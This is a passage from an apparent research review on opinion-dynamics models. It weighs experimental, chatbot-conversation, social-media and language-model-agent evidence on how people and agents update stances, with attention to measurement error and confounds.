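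A lasting attachment to one's first estimate would produce much the same pattern. In a Friedkin–Johnsen model with a w of 0.3 and a susceptibility of 0.8, the distance to the group's mean falls by 24% and then by 18%, provided the mean stays fixed. Vande Kerckhove and colleagues' results are good evidence that averaging predicts better than assuming no influence. But they tested neither this model nor bounded confidence, so their results don't show that averaging predicts better than either of them.

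### Estimates have right answers

People in these experiments had a good reason to revise their estimates even if they felt no social pressure, since two estimates usually contain more information than one. For example, the midpoint between the sample answers of 1905 and 1830 is 1867.5, close to the Suez Canal's actual opening in 1869. In Yaniv's first experiment, seeing advice reduced the average error from 56 years to 45. Yaniv calculated that the best weights would have averaged 0.44, so the students gave advice too little weight.

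In a simple case, the DeGroot rule is even the best possible response. If two estimates have independent errors and neither is biased, the most accurate combination gives the advice a weight of

w = variance of own error / (variance of own error + variance of advisor's error).

This formula does not include the distance between the estimates. A weight of 0.27 would be right for someone whose advisor's errors have 2.7 times the variance of their own.

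Ravazzolo and Røisland (2010), in *Why do people give less weight to advice the further it is from their initial opinion?*, show that discounting distant advice can also be rational when judges know their own competence better than the advisor's. A very distant estimate is then a sign that the advisor may not know much. We cannot tell from the weights alone whether people discount distant advice for this reason or because they are unwilling to discuss it, as Deffuant and colleagues assumed.

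Yaniv's third experiment suggests that judges also assess the content of the advice. Half of the advice pointed toward the truth and half away from it. Among the more accurate judges, the weights at the three distances, from near to far, were 0.33, 0.33 and 0.27 for advice toward the truth, and 0.29, 0.23 and 0.18 for advice away from it. These judges probably recognised some of the better advice, because the difference between the two sets of weights was smallest for near advice. It would have been largest there if they had merely corrected their own estimates by a few years, whatever the advice, since a few years are a large share of a small gap. A model in which w depends only on who gives the advice and how far apart the estimates are cannot reproduce this pattern.

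Movement of this kind is still partner influence, because different advice would have led to a different answer. But the weights may not apply to attitudes, such as those toward euthanasia. Bailey and colleagues found that, when judges had only neutral information about the advisor, they took more advice on subjective or uncertain matters than on objective ones. Their examples, however, are stock forecasts and ratings of service providers, about which few people have long-held convictions.

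## Experiments with attitudes and conversation

Psychologists were already testing in the 1950s how far people's attitudes move toward a distant view, long before anyone proposed a bounded-confidence model.

### Proportional change or a latitude of acceptance

Norman Anderson and Carl Hovland suggested in 1957 that people move a constant share of the way from their own opinion to the position a message advocates. In this *proportional-change model*, the distance between the opinion and the position is the partner gap, and the share is the influence weight w, so it predicts the same change after one message as the DeGroot model does after one conversation.

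Hovland and Muzafer Sherif later developed a rival account, *social judgment theory*, set out in a 1961 book. A person's own view lies within a *latitude of acceptance*, the range of positions they find tolerable. Beyond it are a latitude of non-commitment and then a latitude of rejection. *Polarization on Social Media* (2024) traces bounded confidence to this theory. A message in the latitude of non-commitment leaves the person's opinion unchanged, while one in the latitude of rejection may strengthen their commitment to that opinion. The confidence bound ε thus marks the edge of the latitude of acceptance, and the threshold r in Jager and Amblard's model marks the start of the latitude of rejection.

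*Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias* reports that in early experiments, opinion change increased linearly with discrepancy, as the proportional-change model predicts. In later experiments, opinion change rose to a maximum and then fell as discrepancy increased.

Such a peak is weaker evidence for a bound than it seems. *Polarization on Social Media* uses a formula that covers several of the competing accounts. For a distance d on a scale from 0 to 1, the movement toward the source is

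α(1 − γd)d,

where α is the persuasiveness of the message and γ is the rate at which influence weakens with distance. At γ = 0 this is the proportional-change model. For larger γ, movement peaks at a distance of 1/(2γ) and turns into repulsion beyond 1/γ. With γ = 0.8, people move most when the source is 0.625 away, yet even a source at the opposite end of the scale still attracts them. An experiment can therefore find a peak although nobody ignores or rejects anything.

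Aronson, Turner and Carlsmith (1963) showed that the effect of discrepancy on opinion change depends on the credibility of the source. Student participants ranked stanzas of poetry, then read a more favourable opinion of a stanza they had placed near the bottom, attributed to either T. S. Eliot or a student at a teachers' college. When the opinion supposedly came from Eliot, participants changed their ranking more the further his opinion was from theirs. When it supposedly came from the student, the change grew at first but was smaller at the largest discrepancy. A stanza ranked near the bottom will tend to rise on a second ranking anyway, but this regression should be equally strong for both sources. The effect of credibility is therefore probably real, and a model with a single ε for all sources cannot reproduce it.

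### Distant partners and disliked partners

Evidence that people move away from views they oppose is often ambiguous. Takács, Flache and Mäs (2016), in *Discrepancy and Disliking Do Not Induce Negative Opinion Shifts*, point to experiments in which participants saw the views of an opposing group and those of their own group, which was more extreme than they were. Participants who moved away from the opposing group may simply have been moving toward their own.

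Takács and colleagues therefore showed people one opinion at a time, without saying whose it was. In one experiment, 89 sociology students in Groningen rated 31 issues from 0 to 100, saw an earlier participant's rating of one issue, and rated that issue again. Repeating this with other issues gave 617 observations. In another experiment, 100 students interacted with real partners 850 times in total. In 470 of these interactions, the researchers tried to make the partner less likeable, for example by revealing that the partner had acted selfishly in a game or sent a stigmatizing message.

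The regression equations from the two experiments imply these average movements toward the other person:

| Distance between the opinions | Earlier participant's opinion | Real partner | Real partner, made less likeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 50 points | 10 | 7 | 8 |
| 80 points | 17 | 16 | 14 |

The further a partner's opinion was from their own, the more students moved toward it, and they closed about a fifth of even the largest gaps. They moved away from the partner's opinion in 7% of the ordinary interactions and 9% of those with a less likeable partner, which is not a significant difference. However, the attempt to create dislike had little effect, since average liking was 57 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 60 in the ordinary interactions. The experiment therefore shows that a slightly less likeable partner is still persuasive, but it did not test how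 people respond to a partner they detest.

Takács and colleagues also checked for bounded confidence, which predicts that people will most often keep their opinion when their partner's opinion is far from it. In the experiment with real partners, participants kept their opinion in 75% of the interactions with the smallest differences of opinion and in 51% of the rest, and medium and large differences gave the same result. People given advice about dates and distances also tended to ignore opinions close to their own.

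Neither experiment had a comparison group that answered twice without seeing anyone's opinion. This is a serious omission because, with random partners and a retest correlation of 0.8, error alone would account for about 8 of the 14 to 17 points in the bottom row. With a correlation of 0.6, it would account for 16, possibly leaving no influence. Error probably also explains why, among the students who saw earlier participants' opinions, those who agreed perfectly with the other person moved away by about four points on average. They had no gap to close, so any random change in their answer counted as moving away.

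*Polarization on Social Media* reports a follow-up that addressed some of these weaknesses. The researchers recruited 199 politically interested Dutch Facebook users, because students may disagree too little for repulsion to appear. Each participant read short arguments about development aid and about tax deals with multinationals. Another 272 people then read statements the original participants had written, and some were in a control condition that measured how accurate the answers were. The analysis also accounted for the limits of the scale. People moved toward the arguments they read, especially if they thought the writer was ideologically close to them. There was weak evidence of repulsion, but only for very large disagreements. When the researchers used their estimates to simulate a social network, showing people more distant opinions reduced polarization.

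Clemm von Hohenberg, Mäs and Pradelski reached a similar conclusion in 2017, in work that Mäs summarises in *An empirical study on micro influence and macro dynamics of opinion formation*. In one online experiment, people's opinions shifted linearly toward the average of other people's opinions. This could be partly regression to the mean. But in another experiment, polarization decreased when people could influence each other, and measurement error does not reduce the spread of opinions if it is equally large in both measurements.

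### Change that needs no partner

Carpentras, Maher and colleagues (2022) found much less influence in *Deriving an Opinion Dynamics Model from Experimental Data*. They asked people whether they agreed or disagreed with a statement and how strongly, from 1 to 10. Participants then saw whether another person agreed, but not how certain that person was, and gave their own opinion again. The other person's influence was statistically significant but "very weak". On unfamiliar topics, merely asking for an opinion made it shift.

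Most researchers would try to remove such shifts as error. Carpentras and colleagues included them in their model as a real part of opinion change, which at least avoids attributing them to the partner. Researchers cannot tell which treatment is right from two answers per person, but a third answer would show whether people return to their original opinion.

About 4% of the time, people switched sides but kept the same strength of opinion, which can look like moderation. On a scale from −10 (strong disagreement) to 10 (strong agreement), someone at 8 who switches lands at −8. If 4% of the people at 8 do this and the rest stay put, their average falls to 7.36. A plot of average change against initial stance would then show a pull toward the midpoint, although nobody's opinion has become milder. Researchers can rule out this explanation by checking whether the average *strength* of opinion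 has also fallen.

Carpentras and colleagues also found that people with extreme opinions changed them much less than people with neutral opinions did. In a model that combined this effect with the other two (shifts caused by being asked for an opinion, and switches from one side to the other), unpolarized populations became polarized.

### Groups that become more extreme

Averaging models explain group polarization less well, because in polarization discussion strengthens a group's existing leaning. In a 1969 experiment, Moscovici and Zavalloni found that French students who were favourable to President de Gaulle became more so after discussing him in groups. Their attitude to Americans, initially unfavourable, became more negative. Regression to the mean is an unlikely explanation, because random errors leave a group's average unchanged, and any regression in a group selected for its strong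 views would make those views milder.

If everyone in a group has the same social power, averaging cannot change the group's mean, but Friedkin argues in "Choice Shift and Group Polarization" (1999) that some members usually have more influence than others. Suppose four people start at 4, 4, 5 and 6, with a mean of 4.75. If the person at 6 has half of the social power and the others share the rest equally, the group will agree on 5.17.

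This explains how a group can shift, but not why it would shift toward the side it already favours. If one of the people at 4 had held half of the power, the same group would have settled on 4.5. Friedkin's explanation therefore works only if more extreme members are, on average, more influential. They could be more influential because they are more stubborn. Suppose one person starts at 6 and a partner starts at 4, and the first closes 10% of the gap between them while the second closes 40%. They finish at 5.8 and 4.8, so their mean rises from 5 to 5.3 even though they have moved closer together. In a group that leans toward agreement, most of the extreme members are likely to be on the agreeing side, so their stubbornness pushes the mean further that way.

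Averaging cannot move anyone beyond the most extreme initial stance in the group, however unequal the weights. If four people all start at 5 and finish at 6, averaging alone cannot explain the change.

Persuasive-arguments theory, which Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur developed in the 1970s, offers the explanation that people hold a position because of the arguments they know, and that discussion spreads those arguments. Suppose two people each know two arguments in favour of a proposal and one against, and each person's opinion is the number in favour minus the number against, divided by the total. Both start at 1/3. If their favourable arguments all differ but the opposing one is the same, both will know four in favour and one against after talking, and both move to 3/5. If they share the favourable arguments but not the opposing one, both end up with two on each side and an opinion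 of zero. If they know the same arguments, neither opinion changes.

Conversations between people with identical stances are a good test of why opinions change. Averaging would leave their stances unchanged, while measurement error would make them appear to drift toward the group's mean. Persuasive-arguments theory predicts that people will become more extreme if they have different reasons for the side they favour. An experimenter could keep the stances equal and vary only how much the reasons overlap.

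To test Friedkin's explanation, researchers have to measure each member's influence. *Person-to-person opinion dynamics* (2022) describes a study in which participants distributed chips to show how much weight they gave each person's opinion. The researchers then checked how well an average weighted this way predicted each participant's assessment of a threat.

Friedkin and Johnsen also used chips in their experiments with small discussion groups. Members recorded an opinion before and after the discussion, then divided the chips according to how much the others had influenced them. Friedkin and Johnsen assumed that a person's susceptibility equals the total weight they give to others, so the chips also determined how strongly the model tied each person to their initial opinion. With this assumption, the model can predict lasting disagreement from a single discussion, but the experiments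 did not measure attachment to the initial opinion separately. Someone who keeps half of the chips might be attached to their initial opinion, or might just give a lot of weight to whatever opinion they currently hold. The chips also do not control for regression to the mean, because a person whose answer drifted for some other reason may credit the group with the change.

### Do people respond to chatbots as they do to people?

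Conversations with chatbots let researchers choose the partner's stance, as they do in advice experiments, while keeping the arguments that those experiments leave out.

Havin and Kleinman (2025), in *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, asked 200 Hebrew speakers five yes-or-no questions about public policy. Participants then either discussed the questions on Telegram with a person or a GPT-4 chatbot, or read a paragraph about each question written by one or the other. When they answered again, they changed between 18% and 24% of their answers in each of the four conditions, with no significant differences between conditions.

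Havin and Kleinman tested whether these rates differed from zero. That test is too weak, because anyone who answers inconsistently will change some answers, and the study had no group that simply answered twice. Comparing partners who initially agreed with those who disagreed gives better evidence. Because partners were assigned at random, inconsistency should be equally common in both cases. People changed their answers more often after disagreement, particularly in live discussions, so partner influence probably caused at least some of the change.

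People were much less responsive to chatbots in a study by Flamino, Modi and colleagues (2024), *Testing the Limits of Large Language Models in Debating Humans*. In games for up to six players, language-model agents and 97 students debated in pairs which of four diets best combined nutrition with concern for the climate. Players earned points for converting others and for ending in the majority. After each conversation, both players could change their choice.

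| Player | Partner | Opinion changes |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Person, in all-human games | 32 of 250 (13%) |
| Person | Agent | 4 of 134 (3%) |
| Agent | Person | 43 of 134 (32%) |
| Agent | Agent, in all-agent games | 114 of 572 (20%) |

The students learned only at the end that agents had taken part, so a dislike of machines is unlikely to explain the low rate, although they did rate the agents as less confident than other people. The 3% rate after talking to an agent is also a rough baseline for inconsistent answers, so carelessness can hardly explain the 13% rate after talking to a person. But because the diets are categories, the results cannot show what share of a gap anyone closed.

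Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, measured stance on a five-point scale. They recruited 266 people in the United States and gave each person one of 50 controversial topics. Some debated the topic for at least ten minutes with a chatbot that argued against their initial view. Others had the same kind of debate with a chatbot that also had personal information about them. A comparison group read an opposing statement and could search the web. The table shows the average size of the change in stance, regardless of direction.

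| Group | People | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Read a statement | 0.75 | – |
| Standard chatbot | 0.87 | 1.19 |
| Personalized chatbot | 0.93 | 1.48 |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that human opinions barely shifted, because neither chatbot group changed significantly more than the people who had read a statement. That comparison shows only that a debate added little to reading the opposing case, not that people's opinions stayed the same. In the standard group, the gap between person and chatbot shrank by 1.75 points, from 3.46 to 1.71. The chatbot moved 1.19 points on average, so the people must have moved toward it by at least 0.56 points on average.

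Those 0.56 points may not be partner influence. The chatbot always took the opposing side, so anyone who moved toward it also tended to move toward the middle of the scale. Regression to the mean or a general pull toward the midpoint would produce the same pattern. The comparison group cannot provide a baseline for regression because its members also read an opposing argument. The unsigned changes are partly measurement error. If stances have a standard deviation of 1.3 points and a retest correlation of 0.8, people will show an average absolute change of about 0.66 points without contact with anyone.

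The chatbot moved further than the person in 44 of the 84 standard conversations, and the person moved further in 22. The chatbot's movement is also ambiguous, because it may have responded to the participant's arguments or drifted back from its assigned stance toward its default.

### A control group that hardly changed

*The AI's Poker Face*, a voice experiment by Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), separates these explanations much better. In it, 616 people in the United Kingdom rated from 0 to 10 whether feminism had not gone far enough or had gone too far. Most of them then talked to GPT-4o for about ten minutes. The researchers either instructed the model to maintain one of these two positions or gave it no stance. A control group instead made a short recording of their own views. Everyone then answered the question again.

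In the control group, the two answers correlated at 0.94. With a retest correlation that high, the artefacts are small:

| Effect of measurement error alone | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 0.94 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of change with initial stance | −0.32 | −0.17 |
| Correlation of change with partner gap, random partners | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Estimated influence weight when the true weight is zero | 0.10 | 0.03 |
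| Expected regression of someone five points from the group's mean | 1 point | 0.3 points |

Even this small regression did not appear in the control group, where the coefficient of the second answer on the first was 1.02. People with strong views were no milder the second time. The coefficient was above the correlation, which implies that the spread of answers grew slightly. The controls had put their views into words between the two answers, so this is also evidence against the idea that explaining their views is enough to make people more moderate.

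The figure of 0.94 comes from asking people about one familiar topic twice in a single sitting. People may have remembered their first answer, although Frantzi and colleagues included two unrelated questions to make this less likely. The control group shows how much answers change over the same interval without a chatbot, so memory is not a problem for judging the chatbot's effect. But the figure should not be applied to unfamiliar topics, where Carpentras and colleagues found that opinions shift after a single question, or to answers given weeks apart.

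Compared with the control group, the conversations had these effects:

| Chatbot's assigned view | Effect on a person at the centre of the scale | Reduction in the coefficient on initial stance |
|---|---|---|
| Not far enough | −0.96 | 0.25 |
| None | −0.37 | 0.12 |
| Too far | +0.38 | 0.06 (not significant) |

The two chatbots with an assigned view moved people's opinions in opposite directions, leaving the two groups 1.34 points apart. Regression to the mean and a general tendency to moderate would have affected both groups equally, so this difference is due to partner influence.

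The numbers also allow a rough test of averaging. In a DeGroot model, the reduction in the coefficient is w, and the effect at the centre is w times the partner's distance from the centre. If zero in the regression is the scale's midpoint, the "not far enough" chatbot had a w of 0.25 and acted like a partner 3.8 points below the midpoint, at about 1.2 on the original scale, which is plausible for its assigned view. The chatbot without an assigned view acted like a less influential partner, with a w of 0.12 and a position 3.1 points below the midpoint. For the "too far" chatbot, the calculation gives a position beyond the end of the scale, but its w is so uncertain that a value of 0.1 and a position 3.8 points above the midpoint would also fit.

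The bounded-confidence model fits less well because the people who initially disagreed most with the "not far enough" chatbot moved furthest toward it. With a narrow bound, the model predicts that they would not have moved.

In conversations of the same kind, the same model was more persuasive on one side than on the other, possibly because of how it argued. When participants disagreed with the "not far enough" chatbot, it addressed their reasons in 83% of conversations, compared with 25% for the "too far" chatbot, which also hedged and changed the subject more often. Frantzi and colleagues suspect that the model's training favours one side, but they note that coherent, widely accepted arguments for the other may be scarcer. Either way, an influence weight measured when a partner argues one side of an issue may not hold when the same partner argues the opposite.

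## Evidence from social media records

Nearly all the experiments described so far took place in a single session, and most of the partners were strangers or computers. Social media records cover months or years of repeated contact between people who chose to be connected, so researchers can use them to study whether small influences add up over time or fade. However, researchers can't pair these people at random, and they have to infer both what users think and whose views they have read.

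### From subscriptions and replies to stances

Few users state their opinion as a number, so researchers estimate it from behaviour. In *Opinion Dynamics of Online Social Network Users*, Kozitsin (2020) analysed 1,660,927 adult users of VKontakte, Russia's most popular social network. A statistical model used the bloggers and public pages each user followed to estimate their attitude toward President Putin, from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support). As a check, Kozitsin ran the model on two invented users, one who followed only Meduza, an independent news outlet, and one who followed only the state-controlled RT. They scored 0.38 and 0.56 respectively, each on the expected side of 0.5. Scores near 0.5 are ambiguous, however, because they can belong to people who follow both sides or to people who follow no political sources.

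For exposure, Kozitsin used the mean stance of each user's friends, which assumes that all friends have equal influence.

*D-MODD* (Achitouv, Chavalarias and Fournier-S'niehotta, 2026) placed 691,993 Twitter users on a climate-change scale based on who retweeted whom in 2022. The pro-climate camp is centred at +2 and the denialist camp at −2. A language model's classifications of users' own tweets matched the placement for 96% of 576 users. This check included only users with a clear and consistent stance, so it doesn't show how accurate the scale is for people in between.

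Once researchers have several stances per user, the simplest way to fit an update rule is to group users by their own stance and their friends' mean stance, then record how many in each group move, in which direction and how far. Researchers can also use maximum likelihood, in which they assume a model such as bounded confidence and find the values of ε and w that make the observed records most probable.

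### Milder individuals, but no fewer extremists

Kozitsin estimated stances in February, July and December 2018 and analysed the 1,648,829 users who belonged to one connected network. Between February and July, a period that included a presidential election, 9% of them changed by more than 0.05. Between July and December, 5% did. Kozitsin also counted moves between five groups, which give these percentages for the first period:

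| Stance in February | Users | Moved toward the middle or past it | Moved to a more extreme group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.2 (strong opposition) | 119,876 | 5.7% | – |
| 0.2–0.4 | 302,631 | 7.1% | 3.7% |
| 0.4–0.6 | 884,603 | – | 6.1% |
| 0.6–0.8 | 271,007 | 8.1% | 1.8% |
| 0.8–1 (strong support) | 70,712 | 8.0% | – |

The middle group shrank from 884,603 users in February to 863,139 in December, although people on either side of it were more likely to move inward than outward, which looks like a pull toward the scale's midpoint. The group was so large that even a small percentage of departures outnumbered the arrivals.

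Galton's check is to look backwards from the final stance. Of the strong supporters in February, 8.0% were in a milder group by July, and of the strong supporters in July, 7.4% had been in a milder group in February. Random fluctuation would produce nearly equal figures like these, whereas a real pull toward the midpoint would have made the group shrink noticeably. Fluctuation cannot so easily explain the change in the strong opposition, which 12,633 users joined and only 6,795 left. Some users really did shift toward sources critical of the government, though this alone doesn't show that their friends were the reason.

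### Movement toward friends

About 60% of the changes larger than 0.05 went toward the friends' mean in the first period, and 58% did in the second. This is weak evidence of influence, because about 57% of people would move toward their partner without any influence if stances and measurement errors were normally distributed, the retest correlation were 0.8, and partners were random. Kozitsin doesn't report a retest correlation for the estimated stances, so the right baseline for these users is unknown.

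Users were least likely to move toward their friends when they already agreed with them. The chance rose with the distance between a user's opinion and the friends' mean, often linearly, though in some groups it dropped sharply when that mean was near an end of the scale. The rise fits averaging better than a narrow confidence bound. But moves away from friends also became more common with distance, and moves toward friends outnumbered moves away most clearly at moderate distances. Kozitsin (2022), in *Formal models of opinion formation and their application to real data*, reports that moderate users tended to follow their friends' average, and interprets this as a sign of bounded confidence.

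An average can hide a bound or create the appearance of repulsion, as Kozitsin points out. Suppose a user at 0.5 has a confidence bound of 0.2:

| Friends' stances | Friends' mean | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.8 | Stays at 0.5 |
| 0.6 and 1.0 | 0.8 | Moves up, toward the friend at 0.6 |
| 0.4 and 1.0 | 0.7 | Moves down, toward the friend at 0.4 |

The first two users' friends have the same mean opinion, but the users behave differently, and the third user seems to move away from friends but is moving toward one of them. This matters for interpreting one of Kozitsin's findings. Users who leaned to one side were most likely to become more extreme when their friends were on the same side or strongly on the opposite side, and least likely when the friends' mean was near 0.5. Repulsion could explain why users whose friends were strongly opposed on average were more likely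 to become more extreme, but so could the influence of a single like-minded friend.

A later study, *The role of the structural properties of local networks in opinion formation* (Cherevichanya and Kozitsin, 2025), used records of about 6.5 million VKontakte users to examine how many of their friends held radical views, instead of their friends' mean opinion. Moderates who had a larger number of radical friends were more strongly drawn to those friends' side. Ties among the radical friends mostly made no difference or reduced the effect. The first result fits DeGroot averaging, in which each additional radical friend shifts the average. But a single round of averaging takes no account of ties among friends, so it cannot explain why those ties sometimes reduced the effect. Cherevichanya and Kozitsin see the reduction as support for a rival theory, structural diversity, in which friends from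 separate circles have more influence than friends who know each other.

### A model fitted to ten years of Reddit

In *Learning Opinion Dynamics From Social Traces*, Monti, De Francisci Morales and Bonchi (2020) fitted Jager and Amblard's model, which has separate thresholds for attraction and repulsion, instead of counting opinion changes. Their data cover 375 frequent commenters on US politics from 2008 to 2017, in monthly steps, with about 90,000 replies and 144,000 records of users posting in particular Reddit forums.

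Monti and colleagues used an algorithm to infer people's stances instead of scoring them in advance. It starts by guessing each person's stance, uses the guesses to estimate whether each reply attracted or repelled the person who wrote it, and updates the stances accordingly. It then adjusts the initial guesses to make the observed replies and posts more probable. The researchers ran the algorithm with four pairs of thresholds. On artificial data, the pair used to generate the data usually fitted best.

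On the Reddit data, a version with a wide range of attraction fitted best, and a version in which many distant encounters have no effect also fitted well. The version with frequent repulsion fitted worst by far. Monti and colleagues plot the likelihoods without stating numerical margins, but they conclude that repulsion was negligible among these users. The comparison provides less evidence for choosing between bounded confidence and DeGroot averaging, because all four versions had a confidence bound and the two that fitted well differ mainly in its width.

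The thresholds also may not describe changes of opinion. Monti and colleagues fixed the influence weight at 0.001 per attracting reply and 0.0001 per repelling one. The average user wrote about 240 of the replies. Even if all of them attracted the user toward the same fixed stance, the user would move only 21% of the way there in ten years. The likelihood must therefore depend heavily on who replied to whom and where people posted, so the thresholds may mostly reflect whom users talk to.

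Some of the inferred stances are also odd. With the forum for Donald Trump's supporters fixed at 1, the algorithm put r/progressive at 0.99 and r/Conservative at −1. Two checks against data the algorithm had not used gave results in the expected direction, but both effects were small. Users tended to receive better scores in forums closer to their inferred stance (the correlation between distance and score was −0.127). In exchanges that looked like conflicts, the median distance between the two users was 0.06 greater than in other exchanges, on a scale 2 points long.

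### Encounters that left no record

People who mostly talk to others with similar views can appear to have a confidence bound even if anyone could influence them. In *Quantifying opinion homophily in online social networks*, Luan, Ancona and colleagues (2026) measured the span from the lowest to the highest stance among the people each Reddit or Twitter user replied to or followed. These spans were narrower than in networks with randomly rearranged links, by about 0.6 standard deviations in the two reply networks. The contrast was strongest in a network of Twitter follows. Luan and colleagues call the span a "confidence range", but they measured contact, not opinion change, so a person with a narrow range may ignore distant views or may never come across them.

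The same problem affects estimates of influence. Suppose everyone closes 10% of the gap to any friend whose post they read. If the platform shows them posts from 80% of their like-minded friends and 10% of their distant ones, a researcher who assumes they read every friend's posts will estimate an influence weight of 0.08 for like-minded friends and 0.01 for distant ones. That looks like bounded confidence, though the users are averaging as in DeGroot's model. To distinguish the two models, the researcher needs to know which posts the platform showed each user.

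Retweets create the opposite error. They usually record agreement, while a post that someone read and dismissed isn't recorded. A researcher who treats retweets as the only encounters will therefore see every encounter as successful and overestimate ε. Lenti, Monti and De Francisci Morales (2023), in *Likelihood-Based Methods Improve Parameter Estimation in Opinion Dynamics Models*, correct for this by averaging over all the pairs who could have met without effect. They tested their method on simulated groups of 100 agents, with true values of ε between 0 and 0.5. In some tests they hid the unsuccessful encounters, and in others they hid the agents' stances and revealed only yes-or-no posts based on them. Across all tests, the median error in ε was 0.013, compared with 0.040 for the more common method of running simulations until their summary statistics resemble the data.

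That correction relies on the simulated agents having met at random and on the researchers knowing how many encounters had taken place. Neither is true of records from a platform that selects what people see.

Even with complete records of encounters, the parameters of a bounded-confidence model can be hard to estimate. Borile, Lenti and colleagues (2025), in *Bias and Identifiability in the Bounded Confidence Model*, found that ε was easy to estimate when they knew w, with an average error of about 0.001 in groups of only ten agents. When they knew ε instead, their estimates of w were 10–15% too high, and more data did not remove the bias. They suggest this is because only successful encounters provide information about w, and these are more common when w is high. When they estimated both together, very different combinations sometimes fitted the data almost equally well.

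Borile and colleagues also used simulated data, and each team fitted the same model it had used to generate the data. The results show how well researchers could estimate a bound if people had one, but don't give a value of ε for real users.

### Similar friends

Even a perfect record of what users read would not separate influence from *homophily*, the tendency of similar people to form ties. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) shows that researchers generally cannot tell the two apart without strong assumptions. They are confounded when a trait that brings people together also affects how they change later. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) gives the example of two students, Pat and Lee, who become friends because both have recently been injured. The injuries also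 change both students' weight, so one friend's weight gain seems to have spread to the other.

Something similar could have happened on VKontakte. Suppose two friends of the same age both turned against the Russian government because of its unpopular 2018 pension reform, but one unfollowed pro-government pages in June and the other in September. In the records, the second would appear to have moved toward the first. Kozitsin limited much of the analysis to users whose friends' mean changed by less than 0.05 over the same period, which removes most simultaneous reactions but not delayed ones like this. Kozitsin also had only one list of friendships, from July 2018, so in the first period some of the "friends" may have met the user only after the user's stance had changed.

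The measured similarity between friends was modest. Strong opponents of the government made up 15% of other strong opponents' friends, compared with the 8% expected if ties were random. The low figure is only partly reassuring, because friends with different current stances may still share the traits that determine how they react to the next event.

Researchers can adjust for traits such as age and location, but social media records seldom contain everything that matters. Another common strategy uses one-sided ties, in which one person names another as a friend and the other does not reciprocate. Influence should run mainly toward the person who did the naming, whereas similarity is mutual. Shalizi and Thomas show that this reasoning fails because homophily can produce the same asymmetry in the regression coefficients.

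### Noise in a population with two camps

Errors in estimated stances cause regression to the mean, as they do in surveys. In a polarized population, however, estimates can regress toward the nearer camp instead of the middle.

Achitouv and colleagues followed Twitter users' estimated stances from week to week and found that they drifted away from the scale's midpoint at 0 and toward +2 or −2, whichever was nearer. Bounded confidence predicts such a drift toward the nearest concentration of opinion, but measurement error alone would also produce it if, for example, half of all users always held a stance of −2, half always held +2, and each estimate included a random, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. An error of that size is plausible, because the estimates for individual accounts with a clear stance had an average standard deviation of 1.08 over the year.

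| First estimate | Average next estimate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.52 |
| 1 | 1.93 |
| 3 | 2.00 |

A user estimated at 1 is about 55 times as likely to belong to the camp at +2 as to the camp at −2, so the next estimate will probably be close to 2. The estimates drift toward the camps even though nobody has changed their mind. If most of a user's friends belong to the same camp as the user, the drift will also look like influence from friends.

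Long records can help test for regression to the mean because they include a third measurement. Kozitsin's data could show whether VKontakte users who moved toward their friends between February and July had moved back by December, but Kozitsin analysed the two periods separately. A move back could reflect either temporary error or the pull of a user's initial opinion, as in the Friedkin–Johnsen model, but a move that lasted until December would be hard to attribute to temporary noise.

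## Language-model agents: peer influence against the model's default stance

In a simulation with language-model agents, researchers can control who reads what and repeat a discussion with one partner replaced. Neither is possible with social media records. But the agents usually all run on the same model, so they may agree because they all drift toward that model's default stance.

*Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues, 2024) described agents drifting toward their model's own leaning in debates between a Republican agent, a Democratic agent and a "Default" agent with no assigned politics. The agents ran on GPT-3.5 and repeatedly rated their views from 0 to 10. When the Default agent leaned to one side, the partisan agent on the other side tended to give up much of its position. That could be partner influence, since the agent was also moving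 toward its opponent, but agents drifted toward the model's leaning even when the Default agent did not take part.

### From instructions to an update rule

Researchers start by writing a stance into each agent's instructions. Probine and colleagues used five levels from −1 (complete disagreement) to 1 (complete agreement). The instructions for an agent at −0.5, for example, described it as a social media user who was "skeptical of the statement".

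A network then determines which agents read each other's messages. In this simulation, a program repeatedly picked an agent at random and showed it up to ten earlier posts by its neighbours. The agent wrote a private justification of its position, then a public post. Its instructions repeated the assigned stance each time.

The next step is to turn the messages into numbers. Probine and colleagues used a program that measures how similar two texts are in stance. They scored each post by taking its similarity to a sentence in favour of the statement and subtracting its similarity to a sentence against it. Yazici and colleagues had a second language model score the messages. Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, instead asked the agents for their opinions after each round, then removed the question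 from their memory so that it could not affect the discussion.

Finally, the researchers choose an update rule and find the weights with which it best predicts each stance from the previous ones.

The first of these steps can fail unnoticed. Brockers and colleagues instructed a Llama agent to disagree strongly that vaccinations are necessary for public health. The agent summarised the scientific consensus instead and scored 1.99 on their scale from −2 to 2. A researcher who recorded the assigned stance of −2 as the initial one would measure a shift of nearly four points, although the agent had never held the assigned view.

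### Thirty agents with one default

Probine and colleagues simulated groups of 30 agents discussing climate change, gun control or vaccines. Each group ran on one of three small models: Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), Qwen3 (8 billion) or Gemma 3 (4 billion). Their update rule adds a default stance, shared by all the agents in a group, to the Friedkin–Johnsen model:

next stance = self-weight × own current stance + neighbour weight × neighbours' mean stance + anchor weight × own initial stance + default weight × default stance.

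The four weights add up to 1. They compared eight models, produced by leaving out one or more terms or by giving neighbours with similar stances more weight. For each combination of language model and topic, they fitted the weights to 24 runs and used them to predict eight others. The weights below come from the fullest version. The last column shows how much adding a default stance reduced the Friedkin–Johnsen model's error in predicting the group's mean.

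| Model and topic | Neighbour weight | Anchor weight | Default weight | Default stance | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, climate | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.68 | 81% |
| Llama, gun control | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.85 | 82% |
| Llama, vaccines | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.60 | 88% |
| Qwen, climate | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.54 | 56% |
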